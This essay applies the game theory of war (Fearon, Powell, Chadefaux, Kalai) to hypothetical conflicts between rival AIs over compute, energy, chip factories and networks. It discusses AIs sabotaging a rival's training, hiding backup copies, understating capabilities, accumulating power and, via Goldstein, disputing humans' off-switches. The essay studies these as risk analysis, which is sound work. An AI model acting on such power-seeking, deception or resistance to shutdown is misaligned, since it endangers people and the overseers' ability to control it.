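Clifton thinks early AIs might be able to start destructive conflicts well before they can examine a rival's inner workings or design a more transparent successor. If so, they might be little better than humans at resolving uncertainty about each other's strength. Even an AI that could build such a successor might hesitate, because the work could take time and resources while its rival got ahead.

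## Can compute, energy and matter be divided?

Suppose A and B both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. They could still fail to reach a deal if the thing they want can't be divided. A's share would then be either 0 or 100 units, both outside the bargaining range of 48 to 68, and whichever AI got nothing would rather fight.

A deal can exist even if a resource doesn't divide finely. If the capacity came in two blocks of 50 units, A and B could take one each, since 50 lies inside the range. The range is as wide as the amount a fight would destroy, here 20 units, so blocks smaller than that always allow at least one acceptable division. With larger blocks, whether any division falls inside the range depends on luck. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, the range would be 56 to 76, and two blocks of 50 would offer no division inside it. This is why Fearon says that war over an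 indivisible issue could be rational given "small costs for fighting and bad luck."

Dividing a resource can also damage it. A large cluster of processors with fast connections between them can do work that two separate halves can't. Suppose that splitting the cluster wastes 10 of its 100 units. The remaining 90 are still more than the 80 that a fight would leave, so A could take 53 and B 37, and both would be better off than fighting. If splitting wasted 30 units, only 70 would remain, and at least one AI would do better by fighting. Dividing the resource can therefore leave both AIs better off only if it wastes less than fighting would.

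### Why Fearon thought indivisibility was rare

Fearon doubts that many disputes between states are indivisible. Most involve several issues, which allows many settlements. States can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

A side payment works in the running example too. If A and B both value an object at 100 units, A could keep it and give B something else worth between 32 and 52 units. A's net gain would then be 48 to 68 units, which is the original bargaining range. Game Theory 101's *Issue Indivisibility*, a course page on the bargaining model, concludes that because of side payments, indivisibility explains war in theory but not in practice.

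But A must have something to pay with. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011), which studies trades between software agents, notes that the standard theory assumes every agent has unlimited money, and questions this assumption when the agents are negotiating over scarce resources. If A had only 20 units' worth of other property, it couldn't buy B out. B might be able to buy A out instead, but that would take at least 48. *Peace Through Side Payments* (2021) models a contest in which one party can either offer to pay its rival to leave or ask for payment to leave. The paper treats the conditions for peace as an open question, so the option of paying may not be enough.

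Rivals can also link one dispute to another. If A and B disputed a factory worth 60 units and a power station worth 40, neither of which would work if split, A could take the factory and B the power station.

Fearon suggests that when an issue has only two possible outcomes, the parties could alternate between them or choose at random. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But states often don't use such methods. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and it probably occurred to nobody that the candidates could take turns. Alternating kings would have violated too many conventions to work. Fearon thinks obstacles like this, often in domestic politics, explain why states fail to divide an issue better than the nature of the issue does.

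### Going through the resources

Processor time can be divided very finely. Data centres already share it among many users by assigning them different machines or different times on the same machine. Two AIs that both needed a whole cluster could take turns. Electricity can be divided by the kilowatt-hour and raw material by the tonne. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes compute allocation among the things AIs might bargain over.

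A chip factory is harder to divide, because half a production line may produce nothing. But the AIs would want the factory only for its chips, so one of them could run it and deliver an agreed share of the chips to the other. The AI receiving them would risk late deliveries and hidden flaws.

If both AIs held copies of the credentials that control a network, either could change them and lock the other out. Cryptographic methods can split a key so that it works only when both holders take part. This would give each AI a veto, and the network might go unmanaged whenever they disagreed. The AIs could also separate the network into two parts, but they would lose whatever it gained from running as a whole.

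These digital cases could matter more than the physical ones. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* suggests that AIs may care little about territory and physical resources, and may instead fight over access to crucial information or control of large parts of the internet. The paper is about wars between AIs and humans, but the same could be true of rival AIs. Information is unusual because both sides can have all of it, so it becomes indivisible only if an AI needs its rival not to have it, as with a password or the design of a secret weapon.

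Finally, only one site may have a large power supply, cooling water and fast data connections. Both AIs could put machines there, much as competing companies rent space in the same building. If there were room for only one, the AI that used the site could compensate the other with processor time. Instrumental convergence gives AIs a reason to compete, but it also means that nearly any AI could use processor time, which makes it something close to a common currency.

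### Goals that make a share worthless

A resource could be divisible and still have no split that works for both sides. Suppose A's only goal is to finish a calculation by a fixed date, which takes at least 70 units of capacity, so a smaller share is worth nothing to it. B has a similar project that takes at least 50 units. Together they need 120 units, more than is available, so they can't both succeed.

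This is a problem only when the thresholds add up to more than the total. If A needed 55 units and B needed 40, they could divide the capacity and both be certain of success, which would be impossible if they fought. Thresholds can therefore make a deal easier than between AIs that always want more. The problem also depends on the deadline, because without it A could use all the capacity first and then hand it over to B.

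An AI might also value only sole control, so that a data centre it shared would be worth no more to it than one it had lost. If it wanted nothing else, compensation wouldn't help. But the usual argument for expecting AIs to compete gives little reason to expect this kind of goal. An AI that wants as many digits of pi as possible, for example, would always want more processors, but it could use each one it got, so even part of a data centre would be useful to it.

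*Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* considers software agents whose goals can't both be met and who can't make side payments. It proposes that they toss a weighted coin to decide which achieves its goal. If they can't agree on the weighting, the world stays as it was. If A and B couldn't agree, they would face a fight, so they would have more reason to agree than these agents do.

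### Powell's lottery

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell uses this idea to object to Fearon. He argues that an indivisible prize doesn't eliminate the bargaining range, because there is always a lottery that both sides prefer to fighting.

A fight over a single object is already a kind of lottery, but one that damages the prize. A and B could instead draw lots with the same odds and give the undamaged object to the winner:

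| Method | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.6 × 80 = 48 | 0.4 × 80 = 32 |
| Lottery with the same odds | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 0.4 × 100 = 40 |

The lottery is worth a share p of the prize to A and a share 1 − p to B, so both prefer it to fighting whenever d is greater than zero.

Any lottery that gives A between a 48 and a 68 percent chance of getting the object is better for both than fighting, so the odds don't have to match the odds of winning a fight. In effect, A and B can divide the probability of getting the object instead of the object itself. They would still have to bargain over the odds. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation* suggests choosing the weighting that maximises the product of the two agents' utilities. If A and B measured utility as their gain over fighting, A would get a 58 percent chance.

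Powell shows that the argument doesn't depend on how the dispute would otherwise play out. It might involve threats, offers and several rounds of fighting, but there is some chance that A prevails, some chance that B does, and some average loss in each case. A lottery with the same chances and no losses gives both sides more. Powell assumes that both sides have the same information and so agree on those chances. Without that assumption, hidden strength would cause the same trouble when they negotiate odds as when they negotiate shares.

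The argument also covers risk-seeking AIs, such as the earlier pair that valued capacity by its square and could not agree on any split. To them, the whole prize is worth 10,000 and the damaged prize 6,400. Drawing lots instead of fighting would raise A's expected value from 3,840 to 6,000 and B's from 2,560 to 4,000. Powell credits Fearon with pointing out this extension.

But a lottery is better than fighting only if fighting leaves the parties worse off by their own standards, and with threshold goals it might not. In the earlier case where A needs 70 units and B needs 50, a fight leaves the winner with 80, which is enough for either project, so A succeeds with probability 0.6 whether it fights or draws lots. The 20 units destroyed would be a loss to humans who could have used them, but not to either AI. If there were some chance that the fight would destroy more than 30 units, A would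 prefer the lottery and could offer B slightly better odds for agreeing to it. And if A needed 90 units, even a victory would leave it short, so it should accept almost any odds in a lottery.

### After the draw

The lottery's weakness is that the loser still gains by attacking. If A wins, B holds nothing and an attack is still worth 32 units to it, so B attacks. If B wins, A attacks because an attack is worth 48 units to it. Both can foresee this, so the lottery is worth no more to them than the fight it was supposed to replace. Clifton describes the same problem with two countries that draw lots for a holy site, where the loser has no reason to concede unless some commitment holds it to the result.

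Powell compares the lottery to arbitration in a contract dispute. If arbitration gives each side roughly the same chance as a court would, both should prefer it because it is cheaper. But arbitration only helps if the loser can't ignore the ruling and go to court anyway. He concludes that war has two rationalist explanations, private information and commitment problems, and that indivisibility is a commitment problem.

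Other sources classify indivisibility differently. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a set of lecture slides from 2023, still lists indivisible resources separately, alongside uncertainty and shifting power. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) mentions indivisibility only in a footnote, and adds there that some attribute it to an inability to commit to a gamble. Clifton's six causes also include indivisibility, paired with an inability to randomise. For AIs, randomising is probably easier than making the loser honour the result, since cryptographers have developed ways for two parties who distrust each other to toss a coin remotely.

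Powell's argument shows that a deal exists, but the deal is harder to keep when the prize is indivisible. If A and B could split the capacity 58 to 42, attacking would give B an expected 32 units instead of a certain 42, and A an expected 48 instead of a certain 58. As long as the odds of winning stayed the same, neither would gain by breaking the agreement, even if nobody could enforce it. If they instead held a lottery for the whole capacity, the loser would get nothing and so would always gain by breaking the agreement.

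Some other arrangements are closer to a split than to a lottery. If A ran the chip factory and sent B 42 percent of the output, B would always expect more from future deliveries than from an attack. A would have a reason to keep delivering, because stopping could start a fight that was worth less to A than the deal. Taking short turns on the cluster works similarly. An AI that waits a day for its turn still expects nearly its full share of future use, while one that waits ten years might get a worn-out machine or nothing.

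A single large payment is less stable, because B could accept it and then attack anyway. Paying B a regular rent for staying away would avoid this. So for a chip factory or a unique site, A and B should generally prefer sharing its output over time to drawing lots for it. Drawing lots is most useful when the benefits can't be spread out, as with threshold goals and a deadline. These cases also depend most on whether AIs can make binding promises.

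### What contested territory suggests

Some political scientists think indivisibility matters more in human conflicts than Fearon allowed. Ron Hassner argues that people see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that other disputed territory can come to seem indivisible the longer a dispute lasts. Breger (2021) describes this attitude in Jerusalem, where many on both sides think that having anything less than absolute control of a place is the same as having nothing. Some religious people feel that sacred ground stops being sacred if the other side even sets foot on it, so humans too can have goals that require sole control.

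Goddard's *Uncommon Ground* (2006) argues that territory can come to appear indivisible because of how the parties justify their claims to it. Her cases are Jerusalem, Ireland, Kosovo and Kashmir. Negotiators choose justifications that will win them support, but a justification that appeals to one group may alienate others. Some justifications build ties between the two sides and let each recognise the other's claim as legitimate, while others lock the parties into incompatible positions and make the territory appear indivisible, even though nobody intended this.

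There is evidence that even sacred places can be shared. Hayden (2018), in *Competitive Sharing of Supposedly Indivisible Sacred Spaces*, objects to Hassner's view because followers of incompatible religions, including Hindus and Muslims in India, have shared sacred sites in many places and periods. Sosis, in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible*, accepts that holy buildings and objects are generally indivisible but argues that sacred land is different. People's idea of the land is abstract and may not match its physical boundaries, so they can keep the idea while giving up some of the ground. He notes that successive Israeli governments proclaimed Gaza eternally united with Israel, yet Israel transferred its governance in 1993 and removed the settlements in 2005.

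Powell replies to this literature that some issues may lead states to bargain harder, but a lottery would still be better for both sides than a war. That seems right for material payoffs. But a government that has told its supporters a city is rightfully theirs could hardly let a coin toss decide who gets it, so the beliefs that rule out dividing the city may also rule out a lottery.

Public pressure and attachment to sacred places would probably be weaker obstacles to dividing resources between AIs than between states. A government that trades away land has to answer to its public, while an AI that swaps a data centre for processor time elsewhere may have nobody to persuade. An AI would also have no reason to treat a place as sacred unless its goals included that.

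There are some exceptions. An AI that relied on human allies might have justified its claim to a resource in terms that would make compromise look like betrayal to them. An AI made up of many copies with slightly different interests could face something like domestic politics. Clifton also warns that AIs could pick up conflict-prone preferences by learning from human behaviour without correcting for human biases. And an AI might publicly claim all of a resource to make backing down damaging for itself and so pressure its rival to concede.

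The disputes that look hardest to compromise on may have little to do with indivisibility. Goldstein gives two examples from possible conflicts between AIs and humans: whether an AI may improve itself, and whether humans may keep a switch that turns it off. Self-improvement is divisible, since an AI could improve itself a little rather than a lot. But Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on it, because even a limited concession would shift power between the two sides and so change what each could demand next.

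## Why do deals fail when the disputed resource is itself a source of power?

Suppose A and B know everything relevant about each other and can divide the disputed capacity as finely as they like. They could still fight if one of them would later gain by breaking any deal they made, which is called a commitment problem.

Powell argues that commitment problems explain some wars better than uncertainty about the other side's strength does. After a few years of civil war, each side usually has a good idea of what the other can do, so uncertainty should no longer prevent a settlement. Yet 39 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least ten years. Uncertainty also doesn't explain the Second World War well. If it were the only obstacle to a deal, better information should have made a deal easier, but Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's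 aims.

A 58–42 split would hold as long as A's chance of winning stayed at 0.6. But A could use its 58 units to search for flaws in B's software, run more copies of itself or design a stronger successor, and then demand more.

### What a rising AI can credibly promise

Powell considers two parties, A and B, that divide a stream of benefits, which here could be the use of 100 units of capacity in every period. They can agree on today's division but can't bind themselves to future ones. Either can start a fight at any time. A fight permanently destroys part of the stream and gives the rest to the winner. A's chance of winning is about to rise.

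While A is still weak, it can try to keep B from attacking by offering B all of today's capacity and a share of what comes later. But once A is stronger, it won't accept less than it could expect to get by fighting, whatever it promised before. B can therefore count on at most the remainder of the later capacity. If today's capacity plus that remainder is worth less to B than fighting now, B attacks.

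To write this in symbols, let δ be the discount factor, meaning the weight a party gives to next period's benefits compared with this period's. With a δ of 0.9, 100 units next period are worth 90 now. Let V be the present value of the whole stream, and let M<sub>A</sub>(t) and M<sub>B</sub>(t) be what A and B could each expect from starting a fight at time t. Bargaining breaks down if:

δM<sub>A</sub>(t+1) − M<sub>A</sub>(t) > V − [M<sub>A</sub>(t) + M<sub>B</sub>(t)]

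The left side is A's gain in power over one period, measured by what A could get by force. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be divided minus what the two could together expect from fighting. Powell calls this the inefficiency condition. It means that bargaining breaks down when power shifts in one period by more than the surplus.

### Attacking before a rival grows

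A preventive attack is one that a party makes now because its rival will be stronger later. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today, will be 0.9 from the next period on, and a fight still destroys a fifth of the capacity. B has two choices:

- **Attack now.** B expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 units in every period.
- **Wait.** B gets at most 100 units this period and at most 28 in each later one, because A will then expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units from a fight and won't accept less.

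By waiting, B gets up to 68 extra units now but at least 4 fewer in every later period. If B is patient enough, it therefore attacks. For a B this patient, the inefficiency condition is that the shift in A's chance of winning, times the share of capacity that survives a fight, exceeds the share that a fight destroys. Here the product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and a fight destroys 0.20.

A would much rather avoid this. It would promise B 40 units in every period and keep 60, which would leave both better off than fighting. But after growing stronger, A could get 72 units by force and would demand at least that much. B knows this, so it doesn't believe the promise.

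B's motive is to avoid the peace it would have to accept once power has shifted to A, not fear of a later attack. Fearon points out that after the shift there will still be deals both sides prefer to a fight, so a declining party has no obvious reason to expect an attack. He thinks preventive motives have mattered a good deal in practice, and he quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

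How large must the shift be? If Δ is the rise in A's chance of winning, a very patient B attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d, or:

Δ > d / (1 − d)

When a fight destroys a fifth of the capacity, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so A's chance of winning would have to rise above 0.85. When a fight destroys only 5 percent, the threshold falls to about 0.05. Rivals that would lose little by fighting could therefore fight over ordinary changes in strength.

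B also has to care enough about the future. It takes 17 later periods, at 4 units each, to make up for the 68 units B gives up by attacking now. B attacks only if its discount factor is above about 0.94. If a period is a month, B must value a unit of capacity a year from now at least half as much as a unit today.

Speed matters for the same reason. If A's rise took ten periods instead of one, A could give B most of the capacity throughout the transition, and B would attack only if its discount factor were above about 0.994. If each period is a month, B would have to value a unit a year away at 0.93 units or more today. So whether a shift counts as fast depends on how patient the declining party is. An AI that must finish its project this month has little reason to care how strong its rival will be next year, while an AI that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible, no matter when,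 might hardly discount the future.

These thresholds can overstate the chance of peace because they assume that B keeps everything above A's war payoff once A has grown. Powell gets this result by having the declining side make the offers. In Fearon's version, the rising side makes the demands, and the declining side gets no more than it could expect from a fight. B would then get 0.1 × 80 = 8 units per period instead of 28, and would attack if its discount factor were above about 0.74. If B were patient enough, it would attack to prevent even a small lasting rise. A peaceful deal is therefore possible when the shift is below the threshold, but whether B accepts one depends on how well it expects to bargain later.

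### Attacking before a rival does

A pre-emptive attack exploits the advantage of striking first. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. The prospect of future dealings doesn't help, because a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. By striking first, A expects 0.75 × 80 = 60 units and B expects 0.55 × 80 = 44. A deal that leaves neither side better off striking first must therefore give them at least 104 units in total, and there are only 100. If they split the capacity 55–45, A gains by striking first, and if they split it 60–40, B does. Both would prefer either split to striking at the same moment, which would return A's chance of winning to 0.6 and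 leave A expecting 48 units and B 32.

Powell shows that this is another case of shifting power. If A talks instead of attacking, B gets the chance to strike first, and A's chance of winning drops from 0.75 to 0.45. That drop of 0.30 exceeds the threshold of 0.25. With a smaller first-strike advantage, such as a drop from 0.70 to 0.50, A would need 56 units and B 40, so any deal that gave A between 56 and 60 would hold.

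Fearon notes that an offensive advantage creates no commitment problem if it only lowers the attacker's costs, although it does narrow the range of stable deals. If offensive weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, parties that care mainly about survival could even become less willing to fight.

He also doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, but they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages matter mostly because they narrow the range of deals both sides would accept. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, suggests that pre-emptive wars are also rare because states see the danger coming and remove it, for example by withdrawing troops from borders or creating demilitarised zones.

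The reassurance from 1914 may not carry over to AIs. A state's first-strike advantage usually depends on geography and weapons that change slowly, whereas an AI could discover a serious flaw in its rival's software overnight. It would then have a reason to attack soon, because its large advantage would last only until the rival fixed the flaw. But an AI with hidden backup copies could survive a surprise attack and strike back, so its rival would gain less by going first. Rival AIs could also try something like a demilitarised zone, with each keeping its most important machines on networks the other can't reach.

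### Power struggles inside an AI

If an AI consists of many copies with slightly different interests, the copies could also have a commitment problem among themselves. Powell describes a state with two factions. The faction in charge decides whether to fight and has to give the other a minimum share of whatever the state holds. If it is more likely to stay in charge after a victory than after a deal, it may choose to fight even though a deal would be better for the state as a whole.

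Suppose that one group of copies controls A, and that whichever group is in control gets three-quarters of A's capacity. The controlling group has a 40 percent chance of keeping control if A makes a deal, and a 90 percent chance if A fights and wins. It expects to get about 34 units from a fight. Under a deal it expects only 45 percent of A's share, so it would reject any deal that gave A less than about 75 units, but B won't give A more than 68. The other copies could try to avoid the fight by promising to look after the current controllers, but they would have no reason to keep that promise once they took over.

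### Bargaining over the source of power

So far, A's strength has changed for reasons outside the deal, but a deal over compute or energy could itself change A's strength. A can use the same processors to calculate pi or to attack B, and electricity powers them for either use. Every unit that B gives up makes A richer and better able to demand the next one. B may therefore seem to have reason to fight over the first unit rather than give it up.

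Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that this is usually wrong. In his model, two states repeatedly divide territory. In each round, one state announces a new division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The chance of winning depends on how much territory each side held in the previous round, so a state's gains strengthen it militarily only if its rival accepts them.

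The two states never fight if neither is risk-seeking, they can divide the territory as finely as they like, and a small change in territory always causes only a small change in the odds of winning a war. When one side has to concede territory, it does so in small steps, which political scientists call salami tactics. Each concession weakens that side a little in later rounds but also brings another round of peace, so accepting a small enough demand is no worse than fighting.

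The same reasoning applies to A and B. Suppose that each AI's chance of winning equals its share of the capacity, that A starts with 60 units and makes all the demands, and that B's discount factor is 0.95. If capacity had no effect on strength, A could take 8 units immediately and then stop, because B would accept 32 units for good rather than fight. But since capacity does affect strength, B would fight over a demand that large, so A can take only about half a unit in the first round. A's holdings pass 68 units after about 18 rounds and keep growing, and after about 56 rounds B has lost half of what it started with.

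So B resists more strongly when it is giving up a source of power, as intuition suggests, but it can't stop the division from shifting, because its threat to fight over half a unit isn't credible. The outcome in this example also depends heavily on who makes the demands. If B made them, A's share would shrink instead.

In other cases the outcome depends more on how strongly resources affect the odds, which Fearon relates to the balance between offence and defence:

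- **Offence dominance.** A small lead in resources brings a large lead in the odds. If 70 units gave A a 93 percent chance of winning, A would expect about 74 units from a fight, so B would have to give it more, and that would make A stronger still. Fearon finds that the smaller side usually loses everything or nearly everything.
- **Defence dominance.** A side with few resources can still fight well. If 20 units gave B a one-in-three chance of winning, B would expect about 27 units from a fight, so A would have to give some capacity back. The two sides tend towards a stable and roughly equal division.

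It isn't clear whether offence or defence would have the advantage between AIs. A small AI might be easy to defend if it could scatter copies of itself and rebuild after an attack. But offence would have the advantage if extra processors let an AI find flaws in its rival's software faster than the rival could repair them. In that case, one AI could use salami tactics, a series of small demands, to gain control of almost everything without a fight.

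### When a small concession changes the odds suddenly

The peaceful result depends on small concessions having small effects. In an extreme example from Fearon, a river separates two states. Each state can defend itself easily as long as it holds its own bank, but collapses once the bank is lost. The last strip of land on the bank may be worth little in itself, but a state that gives it up will have to accept whatever its rival demands next. The Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, are a less extreme case.

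Similar jumps in power could occur between AIs. One more block of processors might let A train a much stronger successor than B could. A might gain control of the only factory that makes replacement chips, or of enough machines in a shared network to outvote B and change the network's security rules.

A jump causes a fight only if one side is also dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than live with the current division forever. Suppose A holds 60 units but would win a fight with probability 0.8. It expects 64 units from fighting, so B has to concede at least 4 to avoid a fight. Now suppose those 4 units include a power station that would raise A's chance of winning to 0.85. If A makes the demands from then on, B will end up with 0.15 × 80 = 12 units per period, compared with the 16 it expects from fighting today. B fights now if its discount factor is above about 0.83. Both sides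 would be better off if A could promise to take only the 4 units.

As with preventive attacks, the outcome depends on who makes the later offers. If B made them after handing over the power station, it would keep 32 units per period and have no reason to fight. Powell shows that a jump of any size can cause a fight when the dissatisfied side makes the demands. When the other side makes them, the jump must exceed the same threshold as before, d / (1 − d), which is 0.25 if a fight destroys a fifth.

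Resources that come in large units have the same effect as jumps, because even the smallest possible concession noticeably changes the odds. Fearon finds that if the parties are patient and the resource is lumpy in this way, war is most likely when power is moderately unequal. Near equality, neither side is dissatisfied, and a side that already has nearly everything has too little left to gain from fighting. Processors come in small enough units to make this problem unlikely, but whole data centres and power stations may not.

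### How quickly could power shift between AIs?

The thresholds show how far A's chance of winning must rise. One simple way to convert this into a gain in strength is to assume again that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If A's chance is 0.6, for example, A is 1.5 times as strong as B. The table shows how much faster A would have to grow than B to provoke a very patient B that expects to keep the surplus later.

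| Share of capacity a fight destroys | A's chance of winning must rise above | A's strength relative to B's must multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 | 1.04 |
| 5% | 0.65 | 1.25 |
| 10% | 0.71 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| 30% | No rise is enough | No growth is enough |

If a fight would destroy 20 percent of the capacity, A would have to quickly become nearly four times as strong relative to B. If a fight would destroy only 5 percent, a 25 percent gain would be enough. The first row may be the most relevant to sabotage. If B could permanently stop A's growth by corrupting one training run, at little loss to itself, it might act over a very small expected change. The figures would be lower if the odds were more sensitive to strength. For example, if the odds rose with the square of relative strength, A would only need to double its strength relative to B to pass the 20 percent threshold.

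Building more hardware is a relatively slow way to grow. A new data centre needs land, chips and a large power supply, so B would probably notice in time for the two to bargain. Software could change the balance of power much faster. If A found a better algorithm, it could install it on all its existing machines, and B might not notice until A used it.

The largest and fastest shifts in power would probably come from AIs doing AI research. An AI with more processors could run more experiments and use the results to improve itself, which would let it do better research with the same processors. A small lead in compute could then grow into a large lead in strength within a few periods. This might not happen if each improvement were harder to find than the last, or if the time needed to run large experiments limited the research. Still, AI research is the clearest case in which giving up compute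 today would weaken an AI's position later.

Changes in which company has the best-scoring model would be weak evidence about these shifts in power. The lead could change every month while the top systems remained nearly equal, and the odds of a fight would hardly move. Power could also shift while one company stayed in front for years, if its margin grew. Test scores leave out how many processors a system controls and how well it could defend them. A better measure would be how long a rival takes to match a leading system and how much the leader gains in the meantime.

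Power may shift less between rival AIs than their growth suggests, because only growth relative to the rival matters. If both AIs became ten times as strong, their odds of winning a fight would stay the same. Competing systems that buy similar chips and learn from the same published research might grow at similar rates. New methods also spread, because rivals copy them, steal them or discover them independently.

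However, as methods spread, power shifts towards whichever AI is behind, which gives the leader a reason to attack before it loses its lead. If A expected its chance of winning to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, a fight that destroyed a fifth of the capacity wouldn't be worth it, but one that destroyed only 5 percent could be.

Uncertainty about future growth can also deter B from attacking. Suppose the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 will happen next period or not at all. A very patient B that expected to keep the surplus would attack only if it thought the rise was more than about 83 percent likely. Few forecasts of a research breakthrough deserve that much confidence, although B would need less if it expected A to dictate terms later.

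### Could a deal limit growth?

Chadefaux asks why a rising state doesn't solve the problem by agreeing to rise less. In his two-period model, two sides bargain over both the territory they want and the military resources that determine who would win a war. He proves that they never fight, however fast power would otherwise shift. The rising side gives up military resources in the first period, which leaves it too weak to demand much more in the second, so it doesn't need to promise restraint.

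A wouldn't have to give up all of its growth. If B's discount factor is 0.95 and B will keep the surplus later, a deal that caps A's chance of winning at about 0.89 is enough to prevent an attack. If A will dictate the later terms, the cap has to be about 0.64. Either deal could be better for A than a fight that leaves it with 48 units.

States have made deals like this. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers limited their fleets, which involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, placed the French and German coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly so that neither country could rearm without the other noticing. Chadefaux adds that the most common kind of restraint may happen without a treaty. In the 18th century, for example, France deliberately kept its navy at two-thirds the size of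 Britain's to avoid provoking an attack.

Similar deals between AIs could limit how many processors or how much electricity each may use, or put chip production under joint control. Such limits would be easiest to apply to hardware, because an AI can't hand back an idea. Chadefaux acknowledges that states can't transfer knowledge or experience either, but argues that a state can offset these advantages by giving up more of its material strength. In the same way, if a new algorithm let A do twice as much with each processor, A could give up some processors to restore the balance. But B would need to know how good the algorithm was, and A would have a reason to understate it.

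A limit that satisfies B might also leave A exposed to a third AI. In Chadefaux's peaceful model, military resources have no other use, so a state loses nothing it values by giving them up. But an AI that accepts a limit on its processors also limits how much of its goal it can achieve.

When the same resource provides both benefits and power, Chadefaux finds that war can still occur if the two sides value the future differently. Fearon had found a peaceful outcome by assuming that they were equally patient. A patient rising AI can give its rival a great deal now because it expects to recover the loss when it is stronger. An impatient one won't do this, and a patient rival won't accept decline without compensation. The riskiest pairing would therefore be a rising AI with a deadline and a declining AI with long-term plans. Chadefaux warns that how much a state values the future is hard to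 observe, and an AI would also have reason to misstate it.

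## Could AIs bind themselves to a deal, and could binding promises cause a fight?

Several of the earlier fights happen because one AI can't make a believable promise. In the preventive-attack example, both AIs would be better off if A could bind itself to a 60–40 split before growing stronger.

AIs may be much better than states at making binding promises. A government can sign a treaty, but a later government can abandon it, and foreign inspectors can't read a leader's mind. An AI could rewrite its own code so that it no longer wanted to break the deal, then let its rival examine a copy to confirm the change. It could also hand a decision to a smaller program with fixed instructions that the rival can audit. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives this as its example of a credible commitment.

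### Programs that read each other's code

An unconditional promise can be dangerous for the AI that makes it. If A bound itself never to use force, B could take everything. A would therefore want to be bound only if B was bound too. Game theorists study conditional promises like this with program games, in which each player chooses a computer program to act for it, and each program can read the other before acting.

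The usual illustration is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a program devised by McAfee that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect.

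A similar program could prevent the pre-emptive attack described earlier, where each AI did better by striking first. Suppose A and B each hand control of their forces to a copy of a program that keeps to a 58–42 split if the other side's program is identical, and attacks if it isn't. B would expect 44 units from a surprise attack, slightly more than the 42 it gets from the deal. But it can't surprise A, because A's program detects the change in B's program and attacks at the same moment. B would then expect only 32 units, so it keeps the deal.

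Conditional promises can also fail to produce any outcome. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this problem by making each commitment device (anything that chooses a move on a player's behalf) respond to the other player's device, rather than to the move that device chooses. Each shop's advertisement would then have to name a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place.

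With this rule, they prove that for any two-player game with finitely many moves, there is a set of devices that lets the players reach any achievable payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could guarantee itself however the other played.

In the proof, each player submits a joint plan, a fallback move, and a number between 0 and 1. If the two plans match, the devices add the numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to run any lottery the plan requires. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 add to 1.3, which becomes 0.3. If A picks its number at random, every result is equally likely whatever B picks, so B can't rig the lottery. If the plans don't match, each player makes the fallback move it chose to hold the other to its minimum.

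The theorem relies on several conditions:

- **Both players know what the other stands to gain and lose.** *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) covers players with private information, but their commitments then support only outcomes that give nobody a reason to lie about it. Conditional disclosure, described earlier, can go further.
- **The devices can read each other and bind their owners.** Kalai and colleagues treat their devices as mathematical constructs and leave open whether anyone could build them.
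- **The players can draw lots together.** In one of their games, joint lotteries let both players get a payoff of 5. An earlier model of programs that read each other, by Tennenholtz, has no joint lotteries and gives each player at most 3⅛ if they share equally.

The result still holds if each player is free to refuse a device and play the original game instead. It also extends to more than two players if those who keep to the plan can coordinate to punish anyone who doesn't.

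The worst A and B can do to each other is fight, so the theorem implies that any division in the bargaining range could be an equilibrium. Binding promises would let them keep any deal they chose, but the theorem doesn't determine which one they would choose. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and the seller sign the same one. They think people who can talk beforehand will usually manage this, but A and B disagree about which contract is best.

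### One successor for both AIs

An AI that can rewrite itself to keep a promise might also be able to rewrite itself to break it. The promise is secure only if nobody who would gain by breaking it controls the machines the AI runs on. More drastically, A and B could build a third AI, give it everything they own, and have it pursue a mixture of their goals. Clifton calls this a "value handshake" and describes the new AI as a successor whose goal is to act according to the treaty. There would then be no rival to attack, and no separate A that could grow stronger and demand more. The successor could also run a large cluster or a chip factory as a single unit, avoiding the losses from splitting it.

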